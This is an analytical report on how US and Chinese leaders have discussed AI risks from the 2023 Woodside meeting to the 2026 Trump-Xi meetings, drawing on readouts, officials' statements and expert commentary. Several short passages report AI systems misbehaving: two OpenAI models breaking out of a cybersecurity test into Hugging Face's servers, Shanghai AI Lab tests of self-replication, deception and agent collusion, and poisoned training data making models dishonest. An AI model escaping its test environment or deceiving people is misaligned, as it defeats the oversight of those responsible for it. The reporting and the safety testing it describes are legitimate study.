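# US-China leaders' meetings on AI: what they can change without a binding agreement

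## What the United States and China each fear from AI, and what neither can see

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their presidents have discussed its risks with each other since 2023. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but made no binding commitment. It is unclear what such meetings can change when each government knows little about what the other fears, plans or would accept.

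An *information asymmetry* exists when one side knows something that matters to the bargain, such as its own aims or capabilities, and the other does not. Washington and Beijing each lack such information about the other. Each tries to learn it by studying the other's *negotiating posture*, the stance a government shows before and during talks through what it says it wants, whom it sends, which issues it links, and how eager it appears.

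A *pre-agreement meeting* takes place before any text is ready to sign and ends in statements, instructions to officials or further talks. A *non-binding outcome* is a statement or promise by governments that creates no legal obligation. Outsiders learn about both mainly from *readouts*, the accounts of a meeting that each government publishes, which can differ. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record is short and adds little detail. *Track II dialogue* means talks between experts or former officials who do not represent their governments. Such talks continued from 2024 to 2026, while official talks on AI had stopped.

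### American concerns

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has done much of the public talking for the American side, told CNBC during the Beijing meeting that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three researchers in Shanghai, notes that the remark moved the subject from what the two states might do to each other to terrorists and criminals, whom both oppose. One scenario analysts had in mind was an attack on the global financial system.

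This worry was fairly new in the Trump administration, which until then had mostly stressed deregulation. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent then urged banks to prepare for large-scale AI-assisted attacks, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times story carried by News Times, describes informal talks in which American scholars have raised other dangers, including AI-designed pathogens, accidental nuclear war and "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

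The United States also fears losing its lead. Bessent called keeping it "of utmost importance". Before the Beijing meeting, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. After the meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to overtake the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Singer told the New York Times that it took the Chinese company DeepSeek's powerful model of early 2025 for American policymakers to fully recognise that Chinese AI could affect their own security.

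Trump's own position is unclear. On 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's visit to Washington, he posted that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article carried by ChinaTechNews, reports both the post and a Chinese spokesman's response to the same debate that day, which called American talk of AI danger "fear-mongering". By November Trump was announcing joint guardrails.

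### Chinese concerns

Chinese officials and researchers have more often spoken of social stability and state security. Their examples, in the New York Times account, include AI-made misinformation and chatbot answers that breach the country's internet controls. This concern led to China's first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required "safety/security evaluations" whose purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' rights, according to Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Chinese leaders now also appear to worry about AI displacing workers and about the public's anxiety over it, Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

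Other Chinese fears concern the United States directly. At the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss American export controls on chips. Even a relaxation of those controls has caused suspicion, because American rules of January 2026 require certain advanced chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing first. The Fudan researchers report Chinese worries about tampering and hidden backdoors. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

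The idea that AI might escape human control entered official texts more slowly. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. He and his co-authors argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself, would end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. That year a committee advising the science ministry included human control among its ethical norms. Xi adopted the principle in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight, in a passage that also covered food safety, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred from this grouping that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though they did not specify any.

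Later texts were more explicit. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces the wording across two safety frameworks published under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The September 2024 version left open the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The version published a year later added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments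 must keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan blamed lax American policy for the incident in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Slips Out of Control?* (2026), an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article also described loss of control as a danger that more and more people consider real.

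*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). The essay states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that diverge from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan has called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

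However, it is one sentence in a long essay, which Qiushi's website published as *Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together* (2026). Qing Yuan gives as much space to deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and algorithms whose misjudgements could escalate a war, and complains at length about unilateral export controls. Some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, jacquesthibs notes. The recommendations drawn from the essay advise starting cooperation in low-sensitivity areas such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and do not call for a slowdown.

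### Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks

The work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research institute, may be better evidence of Chinese concern than any essay. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published in July 2025, reports tests of 18 models, most of them Chinese or American. The tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In the self-replication test, an agent had to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

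They graded the results against two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and restrict deployment. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication and for deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

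Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the exercise on 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team found that faulty data in 1 to 5 per cent of the training set was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and medium problems but failed those that needed extended planning. That last finding is already dated, because the team tested no models released after January 2026.

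Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai results resembled his company's, and Singer concludes from this that serious concern about extreme risks is no longer one-sided. At least one Chinese developer, Z.AI, has also endorsed the approach. Its staff and those of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, adopted the red and yellow lines for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because a developer cannot recall such a model after release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the triggers for action before release more cautiously. The framework is voluntary, and it is better evidence of what some Chinese engineers think than of what the government would enforce.

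### Threats that both sides have named

After the Beijing meeting, the newsletter AI Safety China published *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which collected Chinese experts' views on what the dialogue should cover. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University listed the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors, and the chance that one country mistakes an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan added fraud, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. Five of the dangers on these lists also appear in the American statements.

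| Threat | On the American side | On the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals using powerful models | Bessent's proposed protocol | Xiao, Cai and other scholars |
| Cyberattacks on banks, power and water | Bessent's warning to banks | Chen Yixin; Qing Yuan |
| Biological weapons | Scholars in informal talks | Xiao; Shanghai AI Lab's tests |
| AI escaping human control | Company heads and scholars; Trump only in general terms | Xi; the regulator's frameworks; Qing Yuan |
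| AI in nuclear and military decisions | Joe Biden's 2024 statement with Xi; Bessent after Shenzhen | Xi's 2024 statement with Biden; Chinese diplomats at the UN |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Chinese officials have by now written more about loss of control than the Trump administration has said about it. On biological weapons, the statements on both sides come mainly from researchers.

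### What "secure and controllable" means

Overlapping lists of concerns can still hide different aims, partly because of language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". For years party leaders have used a phrase that Sheehan translates as "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested they were thinking much more about national security and sovereign control over the technology than about whether a system would obey its operators.

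Both meanings are in use in 2026. Xi's July speech included the heading "ensure safe and controllable", which he explained as meaning that AI must stay under human control. But the Fudan researchers write that China is unlikely to build its computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it regards as "uncontrollable or insecure". An American negotiator who proposes to make AI "secure and controllable" is probably referring to how models behave. A Chinese counterpart could accept the phrase and take it as support for replacing American chips.

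Experts have struggled to agree on such terms. In a long-running Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, participants wrote a joint glossary but could not agree on what "loss of control" means. American vocabulary also reflects American aims. Bessent spoke of building American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spreading them worldwide. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies essential partners in controlling the danger.

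### Capabilities, seriousness and the response to restraint

Neither government knows what the other's AI can do, how seriously the other takes the risks, or how the other would respond to an offer of restraint.

The two sides draw different conclusions from the ample public evidence on AI capabilities. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". The Fudan researchers answer with Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, though American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

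Such rankings cover only the models that companies let others test. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and the public learned of its role from OpenAI. Americans have a similar blind spot about China. Many American scholars and officials believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence, while Chinese scholars insist that superintelligence is not a focus. American researchers can, however, download and examine several of the best Chinese models, whereas the leading American companies keep their weights private.

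How seriously a government takes the risks is harder to judge, since officials can easily say alarming things. The Shanghai tests and the May 2026 rules for agents are stronger evidence, because the tests took work and the rules impose duties on Chinese companies. But *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who had written of catastrophe in 2021, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Gao could hold both views if he thinks the danger is distant, as he suggested in 2024. Chinese observers have the same trouble judging Washington. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, who favours talks, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars see Trump's loosening of AI rules at home as proof that American safety talk is a trap to slow China down.

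There is least evidence on how either side would respond if the other offered restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, which Chinese state media attacked as a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the official criticism dealt overwhelmingly with the essay's calls for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. In the wider Chinese technology and policy community, it found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, but some influential people showed interest in one in private conversations.

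The episode therefore shows little about how Beijing would respond to a proposal for equal restraint that excluded chips. American policy nevertheless relies on a guess about that response. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. He adds that the people who make this argument often begin by saying they are not China experts. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of it in September, when he said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

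### Why each side may overstate or hide its concern

Governments also have reasons to misreport their fears. If one government seems worried about a risk, the other may ask for concessions in return for helping to reduce it. If Chinese officials showed alarm about loss of control, American negotiators could ask for inspections or shared testing, and Cai has written that China would not accept being included in risk assessments that the United States defines alone. If American officials showed alarm, their Chinese counterparts could ask for chips. Singer argues that Washington should refuse any such trade of "chips for safety".

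A government can avoid that position by claiming to lead. Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", which presented the offer to talk as a sign of confidence rather than need. He also said that China had a very advanced AI industry, and a negotiator needs to say something like this to justify the talks at home. Chinese writers also have an interest in stressing how fast the gap is closing, since a narrow gap suggests that export controls have failed.

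Governments can also benefit from overstating their concern. Sheehan observed that by signing the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, China kept a seat in international rule-making, whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text. Chinese commentators make a similar charge against Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who regard both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as ways to contain China.

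How strong a government feels may also affect how much worry it shows. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that Chinese leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, then gained confidence and promised new AI laws once DeepSeek had reached the frontier. China's stronger language in 2026 may reflect growing fear of the technology, or a belief that it can now safely voice a fear it already had.

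## The first AI talks, 2023 to 2024: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed for the first time that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one meeting in Geneva the following May. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments held no further official talks on AI until 2026.

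### Woodside, November 2023

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the same talks as one item of "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on illegal drugs, but does not mention AI risk or safety. Xi named AI, along with climate change, as an emerging area in which the two countries had common interests. He also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked him to lift the sanctions.

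The presidents had therefore agreed to hold talks without publicly agreeing on what the talks would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI agreement modest and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

The agreement on AI also took longer to carry out than the other Woodside agreements. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and lower-ranking military officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not agree to hold the first round of AI talks until April 2024, when Blinken visited Beijing.

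### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments announced different agendas for Geneva. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day before, said the two sides would discuss how each understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI systems. *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could cover almost anything, including chips.

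American officials kept expectations low. One told the South China Morning Post that the talks would not aim at particular results and that no joint statement would follow. Han (2024) reports in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that the discussion was to include how each country defines "risk" and "safety". Another official ruled out joint research on frontier AI and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". In the Reuters report *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Martina and Hunnicutt quote the same official as saying that China's use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined American security. The talks would let Washington state that concern directly.

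The delegations met on 14 May, and each government then published its own account. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China's Foreign Ministry posted its account on its WeChat blog on North America, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
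| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations, and a widely accepted framework and standards |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco |

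Both governments' accounts were friendly in tone. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and China's Foreign Ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive. The ministry also reported that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities, the only point of substance on which it claimed agreement.

Much of the news coverage focused on the complaints, including an Associated Press story that PBS ran as *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Soon after the talks, a Geopolitechs commentary took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggested that the Biden administration had to satisfy a domestic audience before the November election. Each government was complaining about something the other was doing on purpose, which is hard to settle in a meeting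 meant to address dangers that neither side wants.

### The two delegations

Americans usually attribute the poor result to mismatched delegations. In Singer's account, Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Western and Soviet delegations to the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference, also in Geneva, were similarly mismatched.

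The published lists of participants support only part of this explanation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. But the delegation also included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House lists the same bodies. Beijing did send agencies that regulate AI, including the one that later guided the safety frameworks on loss of control.

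The American delegation was led by Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Both were specialists in technology policy. They may have brought scientists, but neither readout names anyone below the heads of delegation. The Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also attended. Each side therefore had people present who could have discussed either AI safety or chips.

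The choice of Yang to lead is better evidence of a mismatch. Geopolitechs points out that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. By giving the meeting to the North America department instead, Beijing appeared to treat it mainly as part of relations with the United States, much as it had treated talks on climate change, and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. Washington had put technology officials in charge and treated the meeting as a professional exchange about risk.

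The evidence suggests that the two sides were mismatched in purpose more than in expertise. Ryan Hass, a former American official who now directs the China centre at Brookings, comes close to this view in the institution's podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and blames a lack of diplomatic preparation, which let both sides arrive with different expectations of the agenda. On this account, both sides were at fault, and officials could have found the problem beforehand by comparing the two announcements. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel describes a wider pattern of past talks between the two countries turning into "energetic airings of grievances".

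### "Chips for safety"

Beijing's main grievance was the American ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Under a possible trade called "chips for safety", the United States would ease these controls in return for China committing to stronger AI safety measures. Singer writes that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024. The Chinese readout of Geneva contains a protest against the controls but no such offer, so it is unclear how far Beijing developed the idea.

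Chinese experts had reasons to connect the two subjects. Geopolitechs reported from expert meetings in early 2024 that most of them cared more about China's right to develop AI than about extreme risks. Some also thought China was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI content, prove that their training data was legal and pass safety evaluations, while Congress had passed no such law and the United States relied on companies' voluntary promises. Someone who held this view could see an American request for more Chinese safety measures as asking a country already under restrictions for a second concession.

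Washington refused mainly because it restricted high-end chips with national security uses to keep China from using them against the United States or its allies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained this after the Lima meeting in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He described the controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a very small share of trade, and said the administration would urge its successor to keep them. If the chips strengthen the Chinese military, a Chinese promise about the safety of AI models does not offset the harm of selling them.

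The trade would also be hard to balance, because the United States could not take back chips it had delivered if China later dropped a safety commitment or kept it in ways that outsiders could not check. And if the most extreme risks threaten China too, its government should want some of the safety measures anyway, so Washington would be offering chips for measures that China might adopt without them.

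But the refusal left the Chinese delegation with little to gain from Geneva on the subject it cared about most. It also supported the view of some in China that American talk of safety was a way to hold the country back. Washington has nevertheless kept the same position since. When American officials proposed an AI incident alert system in September 2026, they again kept export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimmel also recommends leaving the controls to the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them.

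### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The nuclear sentence does not mention AI and is connected to it only by the surrounding paragraph, which opens with the two countries' dialogue on AI and their co-sponsorship of each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations.

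China published two accounts the next day. The main one, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words but leaves out the passages on AI risk and military AI. A spokesperson released a fuller version a few hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both passages. The two governments had described the Woodside and Geneva meetings differently, so their use of nearly the same sentence this time suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand.

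The United States had already taken this position. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who noted that Washington had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, and that China's military had not. The State Department had since pressed China and Russia to make the same declaration. At the Lima briefing, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had only recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. Asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now, but he would not guess at the reasons.

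Neither government defined "human control", and the statement does not cover the use of AI in early warning or in choosing targets. A president with a few minutes to decide could rely on an AI system's warning that missiles are on the way and still be the one making the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in AI Safety China's collection, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on specific red lines and detailed methods for assessing the risks, and later bring in Britain, France and Russia.

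The presidents also provided no way to check that either side was keeping its word, and set no date for further work. Sullivan said he was not predicting further steps. Kimmel writes that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but none of the Lima readouts refers to one. Neither side had released more details by May 2026, according to the New York Times story carried by News Times.

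### Whether the Lima statement was worth anything

The case against the statement is that neither government had to change a weapon, a plan or a budget to make it. A government that intended to automate parts of its nuclear forces could have said the same thing. Scharre had said in May that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear", and Sullivan himself did not think anyone was about to hand these weapons over to AI.

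The reply is that China had taken a new position. Sullivan made a version of this argument, according to the White House transcript. He worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought they had to start with basic principles. China's earlier refusals lend the argument some support, because Beijing could have accepted the same principle at any time since 2022 if it had seen no drawback.

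They do not prove that accepting the principle was a concession for Beijing, though. Beijing may have objected to endorsing an American declaration, or to signing a text that other countries had negotiated, and may have found it easier to accept the same idea in a statement between two presidents. Xi also had reason to end the Biden years on good terms, since the Chinese readouts stressed a smooth transition to the next administration. If so, the change is better evidence of how China prefers to make promises than of its nuclear plans.

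The most modest version of the reply is also the best supported. After Lima, a Chinese official who wanted to defend letting a machine decide on a nuclear strike would have had to contradict Xi, and an American negotiator could quote the sentence without having to argue for it again. People who work on the subject have used it this way. Sun, for example, treats it as an existing consensus to build on. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave a better than even chance of progress to only two, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample is small and came from Kimmel's own contacts, but the officials have seen many talks fail.

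AI Safety China's claim that the Geneva talks led to the Lima statement is less certain. Neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and before the meeting an American official would not say whether the subject would be a priority. The State Department was also pursuing it through other channels. Geneva may have helped by showing both sides that a broad conversation about AI led nowhere and that a narrow one had a better chance, but the public record does not show whether it did.

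### What each side learned

Washington learned that Beijing saw talks on AI as part of the wider relationship and would raise export controls in them, and that Xi would accept a specific, narrow limit on AI if it applied equally to both countries. It learned much less about what it most wanted to know. According to Geopolitechs, American experts had been asking whether China took the extreme dangers of advanced models seriously and would hold its companies to similar standards. On this, the Chinese readout of the Geneva talks gives only general principles, such as putting people first and using AI for good.

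Beijing learned that it could not use AI safety talks to get the chip controls lifted. It also heard that the Americans wanted "global consensus" on AI but would not commit to reaching it through the United Nations. The talks are unlikely to have reassured anyone about American intentions. Chinese officials and companies already had little confidence in American regulation, which rested on an executive order that the next president might cancel.

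A meeting of this kind can still be useful to a government that mainly wants information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, made this case in July 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chu argued that talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed, and said they also help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese delegate who suspects this motive has good reason to read out prepared positions and reveal nothing else, which would explain much of what happened in Geneva.

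### Why no second round took place before 2026

Officials had described Geneva as the first of several meetings. The two governments never held a second, although they had agreed to do so, according to the title of an earlier post listed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The change of president explains most of the gap. In May 2024 an analysis from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan said the incoming team had given no assurances about anything. After Trump took office, his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chips and computing power.

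Competition was also getting closer. Singer told the New York Times that the Biden administration had not worried at first about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of the American lead. DeepSeek's model of early 2025 weakened that confidence as the Trump administration was settling in. Its officials then gave "winning the race" against China as a reason to loosen AI rules at home, which would have made it awkward for them to discuss common limits with China.

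None of this explains why there was no second round in the first six months after Geneva, when Biden was still president. The approaching election probably made both sides cautious, since Beijing had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might soon be gone. The two governments also still disagreed about the purpose of the talks, so a second round with the same agenda would probably have gone the same way as the first. When Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again, Hass advised officials to settle the agenda and their expectations before meeting.

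## Three Trump-Xi meetings in 2026: Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing, they agreed that their governments should talk about AI again, two years after the Geneva talks. Officials first spoke in New York in September. A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Afterwards, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and his Treasury secretary spoke of an agreement on military AI, but neither appears in the Chinese account.

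### Beijing, 13 to 15 May

Before the Beijing meeting, no American president had visited China since 2017. There had been months of expectations about possible deals between the two leaders, on subjects from supply chains and export controls to AI safety, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology. Trade dominated the American account of the results. A White House fact sheet of 17 May 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, credits Trump with delivering for American workers, farmers and industry.

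Scott Bessent gave the first American description of the AI talks, telling CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Beijing announced the government dialogue before Washington did. On 19 May, four days after the visit ended, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

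Bessent and Guo described rather different things. Bessent's protocol was aimed only at terrorists and criminals. Guo said that China and the United States, as "two leading AI powers", needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He did not mention risk. He also put the two countries on the same level, whereas Bessent had said that Washington was able to talk because it was ahead. By speaking first, Beijing could present the dialogue as a meeting of equals, though this also made it slightly harder for Beijing to abandon the dialogue.

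Analysts in Washington thought the visit had achieved little. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new American tariffs and export controls. If so, an AI dialogue suited Beijing well, because it required Beijing to give up almost nothing and gave American officials a reason to put off new controls while the talks continued. The researchers at Fudan University were more positive, but they too claimed only that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

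Officials took four months to hold the first talks. On 21 July Reuters reported that they would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that this would be the first such dialogue under Trump. The agenda was to include the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the race to build them. Asia Times (2026) said it would also include the protection of intellectual property.

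According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July.

### The September talks in New York

Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York the weekend before the summit. This was the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. The negotiators discussed AI along with tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

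The published accounts contain very little about the AI discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman as saying that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", but he did not describe it further. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, much as the Foreign Ministry had described the Geneva talks. On the American side, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel.

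The spokesman left out the 2024 Geneva meeting when he said "first". Different officials held that meeting under a different US president. The two governments had started again within the trade talks rather than reviving the earlier format.

### Washington, 23 to 25 September

Expectations for the summit were low. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the presidents had signed nothing on AI in May and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped. On 24 September, the day of the main meeting, Trump lowered expectations further by posting that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (quoted in The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026).

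At the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries' positions had reversed since the 2023 Woodside meeting, when only the American readout mentioned the risks of advanced AI.

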